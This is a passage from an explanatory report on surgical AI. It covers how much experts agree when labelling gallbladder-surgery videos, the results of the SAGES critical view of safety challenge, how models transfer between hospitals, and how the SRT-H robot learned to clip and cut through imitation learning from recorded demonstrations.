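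| Safety of an incision line, scored 1–5 | 3 surgeons | Intraclass correlation 0.64 for one rater, 0.84 for the average of three | *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition* |
| Eleven phases of robotic gallbladder removal | 2 annotators and existing labels, 39.5 minutes of video | Kappa 0.66 | Borgioli and colleagues |
| Basic surgical actions | 2 specialists, 8,219 short clips | Kappa 0.94 | *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions* |

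The specialists who named basic actions worked with short clips, which probably made their task easier. Surgeons agree much less about safety, and carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. Dayan and colleagues' three experts judged every video twice, and each expert's two sets of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.83–0.92. Each expert therefore applied a fairly stable standard, but their standards differed. The experts disagreed mostly about operations in which at least one of them thought the critical view had not been achieved.

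Grüter and colleagues treated a score of 5 or 6 as satisfactory. In 29% of the videos, only one of the two raters gave a satisfactory score. Their counts give a kappa of about 0.42 for this yes-or-no judgment. The intraclass correlation of 0.63 is for the average of two raters, which cancels some of their differences. The equivalent for one rater is about 0.46. The raters had no training session on the scoring tool, which may have lowered agreement. They agreed least on whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle and most on whether two structures entered the gallbladder. Korndorffer and colleagues found the reverse, with a kappa of 0.6 for the triangle and 0.4 for the two structures.

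Annotators disagree partly about when one phase ends and the next begins. When Borgioli and colleagues ignored frames within four seconds of a phase boundary, kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Dropping the same number of frames at random made no difference. Most of the remaining disagreement (82%) involved five phases around the hepatocystic triangle, such as isolating the duct and isolating the artery, which surgeons carry out at the same time. Merging these five into one raised kappa to 0.83 without removing any boundary frames. Agreement across a whole operation is probably lower, because annotators could leave unclear stretches unlabelled and the calculation covered only frames that both people in a pair had labelled.

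The same annotators labelled action triplets. Their average kappa was 0.76 for the instrument, 0.56 for the action and 0.45 for the tissue. Participants in the SAGES framework had expected this pattern.

### From several opinions to one label

A model's score against one expert's labels can be misleading. Two of Dayan and colleagues' surgeons agreed with a kappa of only 0.48. A model that copied the first surgeon perfectly would have a kappa of 1 against that surgeon and 0.48 against the other. A project with a single annotator can't detect this problem. For *Beyond Instrument Motion* (2026), a medical student labelled how tightly surgeons were stretching tissue in 3,867 clips and discussed the unclear ones with a supervising surgeon. The researchers had no second, independent set of labels, so they couldn't measure agreement.

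A written rule can prevent some disputes about where a surgical phase begins and ends. In *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2025), a phase starts when its characteristic instruments first do essential work and ends when those instruments have all disappeared, and transitions are marked "undefined". This rule makes boundaries easier to reproduce, but a change of instrument may not coincide with a change in the surgeon's goal.

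In adjudication, a senior surgeon settles disputes between annotators. In *Decoding surgical skill*, for example, two senior surgeons labelled the movements in gallbladder removals, and a third settled their disagreements after discussion. Discussion can catch cases where an annotator slipped or misread the rules. But with adjudication, one person decides all the hardest cases by their own standard, and the final label usually doesn't show that there was a dispute.

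When three surgeons label a video by majority vote, the result depends heavily on which three are chosen. Suppose that 8 out of 20 qualified surgeons would say a video shows the critical view and 12 would say it doesn't. If a project picks three of the 20 at random, there is a 34% chance that at least two of them will say yes, giving the video a label that most of the 20 would reject.

For segmentation, researchers can average the surgeons' outlines pixel by pixel. A pixel that two out of three surgeons marked as safe gets a value of 0.67, and keeping the pixels above 0.5 gives a single outline. This outline may follow one surgeon's line on the left and another's on the right, forming a shape that none of them drew. A thin duct can disappear if the three outlines of it barely overlap.

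GoNoGoNet, a model that marks safe and unsafe dissection zones in gallbladder removals, learned from surgeons' labels. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Madani and colleagues took ten frames from each of 290 videos, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut the duct and artery. Three expert surgeons marked the anatomy and the zones in each frame, and a senior specialist in liver and bile duct surgery reviewed their labels. The safe "Go" zone lay in the hepatocystic triangle close to the gallbladder's lower edge. The "No-Go" zone included the deepest part of the triangle and the area where vessels and ducts enter the liver.

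Researchers can also keep every rater's answer and train the model to predict the spread. The SAGES critical view of safety challenge, an international competition for AI models, used this formula for each criterion in each frame:

$$y = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(0.5 + (l_i - 0.5)\,c_i\bigr)$$

Here $l_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ says yes and 0 if the rater says no, and $c_i$ is the rater's confidence from 0 to 1. If two raters say yes with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and the third says no with confidence 0.4, the label is 0.68, whereas a majority vote would record a yes. The formula can give nearly the same label when raters are unsure as when they disagree, though a surgeon might want to know which is the case. For example, three raters who all say yes with confidence 0.3 produce 0.65, and a 2–1 split in favor of yes among fully confident raters produces 0.67.

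### The SAGES challenge

*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers collected 1,000 videos of gallbladder surgery from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video lasts 90 seconds and ends when the surgeon is about to clip the duct or artery. Of the 106 potential annotators in contact with the organisers, 67 took an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings, 27 passed and 20 labelled videos. *MOSaiC* (2023), a paper on the labelling platform, explains that the organisers kept the annotations blinded because people tend to disagree about the critical view.

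Three of the 20 annotators judged one frame every five seconds in each video. Although the annotators had been screened, they often disagreed. In the 300 test videos, all three agreed about the two structures in 77% of frames, the cleared triangle in 73% and the separated gallbladder in 82%. They were unanimous on all three criteria in only 57% of frames.

Thirteen teams entered models. The best reached a mean average precision of 69%, compared with 59% for the baseline, an existing model. Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the systems are "approaching expert-level capability", partly because the top five easily beat an "expert lower bound". But that bound is very low, because it is the score of an imaginary rater who takes the minority side every time the three annotators split.

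The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Whenever three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of them are in the majority, so the average annotator's agreement with the majority follows from the share of unanimous frames:

| Criterion | Average annotator | Best of the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Two structures | 92% | 90% |
| Cleared triangle | 91% | 89% |
| Separated gallbladder | 94% | 92% |

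The models scored slightly below the annotators, who had an advantage because each one's vote helped form the majority. The many frames in which the answer is clearly no also raise all these percentages. On macro-F1, which gives more weight to missed positives, no model in the top five scored above 64 out of 100.

SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) credits the winner, Theator, with about 96% concordance with the experts, but doesn't explain the calculation. Alapatt and colleagues report that Theator's model was right on all three criteria in 76% of frames and on each individual criterion in 88–92%.

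The models' accuracy was only loosely related to how well they estimated uncertainty. The organisers measured the average squared gap between each model's probability and the confidence-weighted label. Theator's model did best, with 0.022, compared with 0.124 for the baseline. Stanford University's model had the highest precision but came ninth on this measure.

### Where the errors fall

Xiang and colleagues used the challenge's individual votes to examine a model that confirms the critical view before the first clip. In the training data, a majority of the three raters failed 495 videos. Xiang and colleagues call 135 of these disputed because each had one vote to pass. They set the model's threshold in the standard way, so that it would wrongly confirm about 10% of all failed videos.

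The model wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 test videos, close to the target. It confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) but only 17 of the 199 that no rater had passed (9%). A model that has learned what experts look for will score a video higher if some experts would pass it, so the errors that the target allows will be more common among disputed videos.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this concentration grows as recognition improves, under a simplified model of how panels form. Their test doesn't confirm the trend, since the less accurate of their two models wrongly confirmed more of the disputed videos (12 of 39). The evidence for the basic imbalance is stronger, but the sample of 39 is small, and the true rate of wrong confirmation for disputed videos could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 37%.

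A stricter threshold, chosen to limit errors on disputed videos as well, cut wrong confirmations of those videos from eight to two. But the model then confirmed only 10% of the adequate videos in time, down from 35%. Choosing such a threshold requires the individual votes, so it can't be done with a dataset that publishes only the majority label. Individual votes still need careful interpretation, since one lenient annotator accounted for 18 of the 20 disputes in the Endoscapes cases that Xiang and colleagues examined.

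### Errors that experts share

If all the annotators make the same mistake, it counts as agreement in kappa. Surgeons' written reports could introduce such a mistake. In Dayan and colleagues' study, surgeons reported achieving the critical view in 92.5% of operations, while the expert majority judged it achieved in 74.2%. Dayan and colleagues suspect that imperfect memory, report templates that assume success, and legal worries explain the difference. Labels taken from those reports would look consistent but wrongly mark many inadequate views as safe.

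Training annotators can also hide shared errors. The SAGES exam screened out people who misunderstood the protocol, but it would also have screened out anyone who departed from the experts' habits for a good reason. High agreement among those who passed shows that they apply the protocol the same way, but not that the protocol separates safe operations from dangerous ones.

The choice of videos leaves another gap in the training data. The challenge excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for example by switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder, so a model trained on these videos has no examples of such decisions. The challenge also required a clear view during the final 90 seconds.

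Perfect agreement with expert labels would not guarantee a safe cut. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a comparison of 11 operations that caused a bile duct injury with 11 that didn't. In the injury cases, instruments touched tissue outside the model's Go zone more often, which suggests that the experts' zones partly reflect risk. But some of the contacts that caused the injuries were inside the Go zone, and others were in areas the model had not classified.

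### Moving a model to another hospital

The standard test for a model uses new videos from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but other hospitals may have different cameras, patients and surgical habits. In *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025) tested how well phase recognition in gallbladder removals transfers between hospitals. They used 104 public videos from three centres and 21 of their own. Models trained only on their own videos reached about 79.7% accuracy on local operations, while models trained only on the public videos did significantly worse. Retraining on both sets worked best. With only 21 local videos, the exact accuracy is uncertain.

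Surgeons at different hospitals may perform the same operation differently. *Challenges in Multi-centric Generalization* (2023) found considerable differences in technique and workflow between gastric bypass operations in Strasbourg and Bern, which made its models' performance vary markedly. In robotic removal of the oesophagus, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that all ten phases differed significantly in length between centres. Their model averaged 87% accuracy overall and 92% at the best centre. Kirtac, Lavanchy and colleagues warn that videos of everyday gallbladder surgery can be longer than those in curated public collections and can contain phases that the curated videos lack.

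GoNoGoNet also did worse on outside data, especially for the safe (Go) zone. Its F1 score, which combines how much of a zone it finds with how much of its marking is correct, fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for the Go zone and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the No-Go zone. It found only 52% of the Go zone. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, probably because most pixels belong to neither zone and are easy to classify.

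The SAGES organisers tested robustness by splitting their test videos by country, equipment and other features. They used each model's second-lowest result across these groups as its robustness score. The best model on this measure scored 59, about ten points below its result on the full test set. Few research groups run a comparable test. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens et al., 2025) reviewed 188 studies and found that 71% relied on small, single-centre datasets and only 10% used external datasets.

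In an external test, a model's score will drop if the new hospital's annotators draw phase boundaries or judge a cleared triangle by a different standard, even if the model recognises the anatomy equally well. To tell whether a drop comes from the labels or the model, researchers can have annotators from both hospitals independently label some of the same videos.

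## How does a robot learn part of an operation from demonstrations?

Labels can identify what is happening in a surgical video, but a robot that operates also needs data on how far, in which direction and how fast to move each instrument. Ordinary video doesn't record that data, so researchers record the movements of a teleoperated robot together with its camera images.

The Johns Hopkins system that clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight gallbladders outside the body learned from such recordings. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, July 2025) presented the system, whose name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. It has two transformers, a common type of neural network, and one sends instructions to the other. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later released a dataset of the recordings, so outsiders can check the data the robot learned from.

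### Recording images and movements together

All the recordings show pig gallbladders, still attached to the liver, that a supplier had taken from dead animals. The demonstrator used a console to teleoperate a da Vinci Research Kit, a da Vinci robot adapted for research. One of its four arms held the camera, and another stayed still while holding the gallbladder almost vertical. The demonstrator controlled the other two arms. One gripped the gallbladder's neck with forceps, and the other carried either a clip applier or scissors. Small cameras on these two instruments gave close-up views, which help the policy estimate depth.

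The system saved four images thirty times a second, two from the main camera (left and right views) and one from each instrument, along with the robot's kinematics. For each instrument, the kinematics included the tip's position and orientation, the jaw opening and the arm's joint angles. Hansen and colleagues list no force measurements, so a policy trained on these recordings has to infer from the images how hard an instrument is pulling on tissue.

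The da Vinci's joint sensors are imprecise, so tip positions calculated from them can be wrong. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, the predecessor of SRT-H, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained naively on such positions often failed. They had the policy predict relative movements instead, such as "two millimetres to the right of here" rather than "go to this point". An error that affects two successive readings equally then cancels out. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which 14 numbers describe a two-armed movement. Each arm has seven, with three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the jaw angle.

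### Seventeen short tasks

Hansen and colleagues divided the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks, using the terminology of the SAGES framework:

1. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder (task 1).
2. It places a clip at the bottom of the left tube and returns to a home position for a new clip (tasks 2 and 3).
3. It places a second clip close to the first, then a third at the top of the tube, returning home after each (tasks 4 to 7).
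4. It cuts the left tube and returns home (tasks 8 and 9).
5. It repeats the same eight tasks on the right tube (tasks 10 to 17).

The left tube is usually the cystic duct and the right one the cystic artery. The instructions refer to the tubes by side, so the policy doesn't have to distinguish the duct from the artery. People had already dissected each specimen until the critical view of safety was visible. The team also excluded about 10% of specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The recordings therefore contain no examples of a person deciding not to cut because the anatomy was confusing.

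A real clip or cut would have made a gallbladder unusable for further demonstrations, so the demonstrators rehearsed each task many times on the same one, using clips that couldn't latch and only partly closing the scissors. They applied a working clip or made the cut only in the last repetition. For the rehearsed cuts, the team later edited the recorded jaw angle to show the scissors closing. Most of the cutting data therefore pairs images of an uncut tube with jaw angles for a completed cut.

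This routine produced an average of about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder, each lasting about four seconds. It also removed most of the labelling work, because the demonstrators recorded each task separately and saved it in its own folder, whose name serves as the label.

| | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladders | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Standard demonstrations | 12,303 | 885 | 13,188 |
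| Recovery demonstrations | 4,892 | 263 | 5,155 |
| Recorded time | 19.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 21.4 hours |

Accounts of SRT-H differ on the size of its training set. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, gives about 17 hours and 16,000 sequences. Hansen and colleagues give "about 20 hours" and more than 18,000 demonstrations, although their times for the two demonstrators add up to 21.4 hours. Both report 34 gallbladders, so the larger figures don't come from extra specimens. Most likely, the team trained SRT-H on a selection of its recordings and later released a fuller set, but Hansen and colleagues don't confirm this.

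### Instructions in words, movements in numbers

One of SRT-H's two models, the high-level policy, looks at the operation and issues instructions in words. The other, the low-level policy, turns an instruction into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy runs every three seconds. It takes the five most recent images from the main camera and produces three outputs:

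- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"
- a correction flag, which is true if something has gone wrong and false otherwise

The low-level policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false and the corrective instruction if the flag is true. It uses this instruction and the latest images from the main camera and the two instrument cameras to compute roughly the next two seconds of movement.

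If the clip applier slides past the duct, the high-level policy should set the flag to true and issue a correction that brings the instrument back. The low-level policy then makes that small movement without trying to place the clip. If the applier is in a reasonable position at the next check, the flag returns to false and the robot tries again. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show the system recovering from such an overshoot, a missed grasp, and an attempt to put one clip around both tubes.

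The robot carries out only part of each two-second movement before computing a new one from new images. It makes about 30 small steps when grasping and about 20 when clipping or cutting. If the steps run at the same rate as the recordings, the robot moves for between two-thirds of a second and one second on each set of images.

Because the high-level policy gives its instructions in English, anyone who understands the language can see when it calls for a clip on the right tube too early and can replace the instruction. But as with other learned policies, a surgeon can't review the instrument's path beforehand.

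*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time, and the right correction out of 18 options 70% of the time. Recovery demonstrations make up between a quarter and a third of the released recordings. On data with that mix, always predicting false for the flag would be right about 70% of the time, so 95% is a real achievement, but less impressive than it sounds. The 70% for corrections is far above chance, but the system would still often choose a different correction from the recorded one. Some of those alternatives may work just as well.

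*SutureBot* (2025) tested whether a model could replace a person in the high-level role in a related system. A robot performed laboratory suturing tasks with instructions from either a learned high-level policy or a human operator, and the results were close. In that test, at least, the robot's movements limited performance more than the choice of instructions did.

### The training objective

SRT-H's movement model learns by imitation. The basic objective appears in Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, an earlier project on household tasks that shares two authors with SRT-H and has a similar two-level design:

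$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,l_t,\,a_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(\pi(o_t, l_t),\, a_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded demonstrations.
- $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, mainly its camera images.
- $l_t$ is the instruction in force at that moment.
- $a_t$ is the movement that the demonstrator made. For a policy that plans ahead, it is a whole run of movements.
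- $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(o_t, l_t)$ is the movement it computes from the images and the instruction.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the difference between the computed movement and the recorded one.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recordings, and $\min_\pi$ means that training looks for the policy with the smallest average loss.

If the demonstrator moved the tip 1.0 mm to the right and the policy computes 0.7 mm, the loss for that number could be the gap, 0.3 mm. Training slightly changes the network's internal settings to shrink such gaps, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset. Shi and colleagues trained their high-level policy on the same principle, but with the recorded instruction as the correct answer instead of a movement.

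The formula does not include the patient, the duct or whether the clip was placed successfully. A movement that differs from the recording by half a millimetre receives the same loss whether it is harmless or puts the clip on the wrong structure. The average also covers only situations in the recordings. When the robot operates, its earlier movements determine what it sees next, so it can reach a situation that no demonstrator recorded.

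### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage this can do. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in situations that the expert encounters, and the task has $T$ steps. In a bad case, the first mistake puts the robot in unfamiliar territory, where it makes a mistake at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to $T$ mistakes, one at step 2 leads to $T-1$, and so on. The expected total is roughly

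$$\epsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,T^2\epsilon$$

Ross and colleagues give $T^2\epsilon$ as the upper limit on the average number of mistakes, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, a policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if no mistake led to another. If the first mistake led to mistakes at every later step, it would make about five, and doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple that number.

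Most slips are less harmful, because an instrument that is a millimetre off still produces a fairly familiar picture. But an operation also consists of separate tasks that all have to succeed. If each of the 17 tasks succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects any failure, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.97^{17}$, or about 60%. To complete the sequence 95% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each task. (The 97% here is only an example. It is unrelated to the accuracy of SRT-H's task instructions, since one wrong instruction doesn't necessarily ruin a task.)

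Errors grow more slowly within a task when the policy computes several movements at a time. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced this method, called action chunking, for delicate work such as threading cable ties. A four-second demonstration has 120 time steps at the recording rate. A policy that computes one step at a time can err on an unfamiliar image 120 times, whereas one that carries out 20 steps at a time can do so only six times. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports this with a theoretical argument that chunking can prevent small deviations from compounding exponentially. However, the robot can't respond to anything that happens while it carries out a chunk, such as tissue slipping out of the forceps.

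### Demonstrations that start from a mistake

Chunking makes mistakes grow more slowly but doesn't correct them. SRT-H learned to correct them from 5,155 recovery demonstrations. In these, the demonstrator deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, for example beside the tube instead of around it, and then recorded how to correct the position and finish the task. During training, the flag was true for these recordings and false for the standard ones, so the policy learned both to recognize a bad position and to recover from it.

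Each recovery demonstration begins with the instrument already out of place, so the training data does not include the movement that led there. This matters because a policy that imitates everything in its training data can learn to make mistakes too. Shi and colleagues recorded household tasks in which operators made mistakes and then corrected them. They gave the operators separate foot pedals for ordinary instructions and corrections, so that software could find each correction and delete the segment just before it.

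Recovering from failures can make the whole sequence much more likely to succeed. Suppose the robot in the 17-task example notices every failure and retries the task once, again with a 97% chance of success. The chance that a task fails twice is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, so the whole sequence succeeds about 98% of the time. If the robot can't undo half of its failures, the sequence succeeds only about 77% of the time.

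The task determines how many failures the robot can reverse. It can withdraw from a missed grasp and try again, but it can't undo a cut to a duct. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested the SRT-H policy in a simulator that generates video of the robot's movements. The policy's failures included missing the duct with the scissors and using them to grab and cut the wrong tube. No demonstration can teach a robot to reverse the second error, so the policy has to detect the mistake before the scissors close.

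### DAgger and corrections in words

Staged mistakes have a weakness: people have to guess where the robot will go wrong. Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, takes the examples from the robot's own behaviour:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action that the expert would have taken.
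4. Add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on everything and repeat.

The dataset gradually fills with situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost of the policy's mistakes can then grow in proportion to $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in these situations, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, as after a crooked approach to the duct, $u$ is small and the improvement is large. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake spoils everything that follows, as cutting the wrong tube does, and the improvement then disappears.

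The original form of DAgger would be awkward for surgery because a surgeon would have to look at a recorded image and state the correct movement of two instruments, without feeling the controls or seeing the result. Shi and colleagues made the expert's job easier by applying DAgger to instructions instead of movements. A person watches the robot and, when it goes wrong, says "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". The phrase temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction, so the robot responds at once. The system also saves the phrase with the images, starting two seconds before the person spoke to allow for human reaction time. Later, the researchers retrain the high-level policy on these examples and leave the low-level policy unchanged.

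Shi and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots that packed bags, mixed snacks and cleaned plates, with 20 trials for each version. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, even though its training data contained them. After retraining, it issued them without help, and success rates rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the task and stage. However, the robots still failed often, even when a person was correcting them live. An instruction can only select among movements that the low-level policy has learned to make, so a robot can't follow a surgeon's instruction to "rotate the clip applier slightly" if its training data contained no such rotation.

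SRT-H combines the two approaches. Its recovery demonstrations teach the low-level policy how to carry out corrections, and retraining on language corrections helps the high-level policy learn when they are needed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* gives some reason to think that the recovery demonstrations could account for much of the robot's ability to recover. It proves, for a class of continuous control problems, that adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording can provide enough information about recovery without consulting the expert again. The proof doesn't apply directly to SRT-H, because the staged mistakes in its data are larger and people chose them by hand. Neither method covers a failure very different from those in the recordings, such as sudden bleeding that hides both tubes.

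### The test on eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. The system completed all 17 tasks on each one without anyone correcting or taking over its movements. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. Only nine of the 17 tasks involve grasping, clipping or cutting, and the others just return the instrument to its home position. If all the corrections came during those nine tasks, the robot made about two corrections for every three of them. Some corrections may have been unnecessary, but the rate suggests that the robot's perfect score, on only eight gallbladders, depended heavily on its ability to recover from errors.

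People still did part of the work. SRT-H paused whenever it needed a new clip or a different instrument so that a person could load or change it, as a nurse or assistant would in an operating theatre. People had also dissected and positioned the tissue. The gallbladder didn't bleed or move with breathing. The extra cameras on the instruments are too bulky to pass through the ports used in keyhole surgery, so the same hardware couldn't operate inside a closed abdomen.

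The Robot Report describes further tests in which the researchers changed the robot's starting position and added a blood-like dye. SRT-H had not trained on tissue that looked like this but still performed well, according to the project page. The dye changes the colour of the scene but, unlike blood, doesn't keep flowing or pool around the duct.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team removed four of them in turn: the corrective instructions, the instrument cameras, the retraining on language corrections, and the division into two policies. They compared the versions on success rate, duration and ability to recover. Their main conclusion was that the two-level design helps the robot recover from poor positions.

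In Shi and colleagues' household tests, that benefit seemed to grow with the length of the task. When the robot had to put one ingredient into a bag of snacks, a single policy without a high-level model succeeded in 60% of trials and the two-level system in 55%. With three ingredients, the single policy succeeded in 5% and the two-level system in 20%. The robot also did worse when a fixed list of instructions replaced the learned high-level policy, because a robot following a fixed list moves on to the next task even when the last one has failed.

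A smaller experiment compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot took about 41% longer but moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. Both worked on the same tissue, so the researchers used modified instruments that went through the motions without clipping or cutting. The comparison therefore measured efficiency of movement, not whether the clips would have held or the cuts would have been clean. A shorter path also isn't always better surgery. A surgeon may make an extra movement to look behind the duct, which would count against them on this measure.

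ZME Science places SRT-H at level 4 on the scale of autonomy. That fits how the system chooses its next task on its own, but Lee and colleagues' definition requires a level 4 robot to be able to complete the procedure. SRT-H performs a few minutes of a gallbladder removal, after someone else has done the dissection and before someone else peels the organ off the liver. Kim and colleagues more modestly call this "step-level autonomy". *SutureBot* adds that SRT-H's tasks demand notably less dexterity than suturing, which requires passing a curved needle through tissue and tying a knot.

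### Who was the expert?

Hansen and colleagues, who made the recordings public, describe the demonstrators as two experienced, non-clinical research assistants, each trained by a surgical resident with extensive experience of gallbladder removal. One assistant worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders and gave 94% of the demonstrations. ZME Science writes instead that the robot "watched human surgeons", and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also refers to surgeons in the recordings. Briefly's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* is the closest of the press accounts, with "a trained research assistant".

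The confusion comes partly from the word "expert". In the theory of imitation learning, the expert is the person or program whose behaviour the policy copies, and no professional qualification is implied. Ross and colleagues used a human player as the expert for a racing game and a planning program as the expert for *Super Mario Bros.*

A research assistant may be expert enough to demonstrate the movements in SRT-H's recordings. The main demonstrator recorded more than 17,000 short tasks, so they had a lot of practice at placing a clip on a tube that someone had already exposed. Relying mostly on one person probably also made the data more consistent. Zhao and colleagues note that human demonstrations can change over time, which makes them harder to imitate. But the policy also learned that person's habits, such as how far to stretch the gallbladder's neck and how much space to leave between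 clips. Hansen and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on surgeons' demonstrations, so we can't tell whether the robot would have learned better technique from surgeons.

The team used surgical judgement mainly before the recordings began. The resident taught the assistants what a good clip looks like. The team dissected each specimen to the critical view and rejected those with unusual anatomy. In a hospital, a surgeon would have to make these decisions for every patient, and the experts who label videos of the critical view often disagree about them. A robot learning the dissection itself would need demonstrations from people who can tell when to stop and look again, so trained assistants would be poor substitutes for surgeons.

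## Where does training data come from, and does more of it help?

Hospitals record plenty of surgical video, but most imitation learning can't use it directly, because the video shows only the result of each movement. If the cystic duct shifts two millimetres to the left on the screen, the surgeon may have pulled it, or the camera may have moved to the right. A single camera also gives little information about depth, so a short movement near the lens can look like a longer one further away.

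### Four sources of movement data

| Source | Accuracy of the movements | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Research robot in a laboratory | The robot measures them, with some error from its joint sensors | Someone has to perform every demonstration, so most datasets last only a few hours |
| Commercial robot in a hospital | The robot measures them, if its maker gives access | The operations happen anyway, but researchers need approvals, privacy safeguards and the maker's help |
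| Computer simulation | Exact | Repeats are cheap, but simulated tissue looks and behaves differently from real tissue |
| Estimates from ordinary video | Position errors of about 6–10 mm in a 2026 system | Video is plentiful, but the estimates are noisy |

*SutureBot* is a typical laboratory dataset. It has 1,890 demonstrations, totaling about six hours, of a research da Vinci picking up a needle, driving it through a wound in a practice pad and tying a knot. As in DAgger, the researchers ran an early policy to see where it failed, then recorded the 454 recovery demonstrations starting from those failures. They also marked where the needle entered and left the pad, so that a person can later choose the robot's entry and exit points on a screen. With chosen points, one policy's average entry error fell from 3.2 to 1.3 mm.

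Commercial robots could supply far more training data, but regulations and manufacturers often restrict access to their kinematic data. Recordings also need interpretation. For example, a surgeon can press a clutch to reposition the handles without moving the instruments, which makes parts of the recorded movement invalid for training.

A simulator provides every position exactly, but engineers have to specify the properties of each tissue. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* notes that even advanced simulators lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials. Sensors can also record hand-held instruments, as in a study on rabbits, but such data is still scarce.

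### Estimating movements from video

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on a mixture of laboratory demonstrations and surgical video labelled with estimated movements. To estimate the movements, software draws a three-dimensional model of the instrument and adjusts its position and angle until the drawing matches the video frame. The change in position and angle from one frame to the next becomes the movement label.

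These estimates differed from known positions by an average of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for curved scissors. These errors are large compared with a cystic duct, which is often only a few millimetres wide. But a constant error does little harm, because the policy, like SRT, learns relative movements. During training, the team gave the policy's errors on video examples half the weight of its errors on laboratory examples.

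The experiment tested directly whether more data helps. Three types of policy learned to pick up a needle from different mixtures of data, and each policy made 20 attempts in each setting. The table gives the combined success rates:

| Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder, ex vivo | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 laboratory demonstrations | 80% | 18% | 10% |
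| 1,000 laboratory demonstrations | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 laboratory demonstrations and 500 videos with estimated movements | 73% | 42% | 20% |
| The same 500 demonstrations and 500 videos, with the video movements set to zero | 72% | 18% | 15% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations on the practice pad did not improve the policies' performance on tissue and may have worsened it. Adding the same number of surgical videos more than doubled the success rate on pig tissue, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

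Chen and colleagues use the last row to argue that the estimated movements helped, in addition to the variety of the pictures. The comparison probably exaggerates this benefit, because a label of zero movement trains the policy to stay still when it sees real tissue.

In a second task, the robot had to cut a clipped duct or artery. Adding video raised success from 12% to 53% on ordinary ex vivo pig gallbladders, and from 17% to 40% on specimens where the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully dissected. The videos came from ImitateCholec, the Johns Hopkins recordings of pig gallbladders, but the team used estimated movements instead of the measured ones. Because these videos closely resembled the test, hospital video might help less.

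### Open-H-Embodiment

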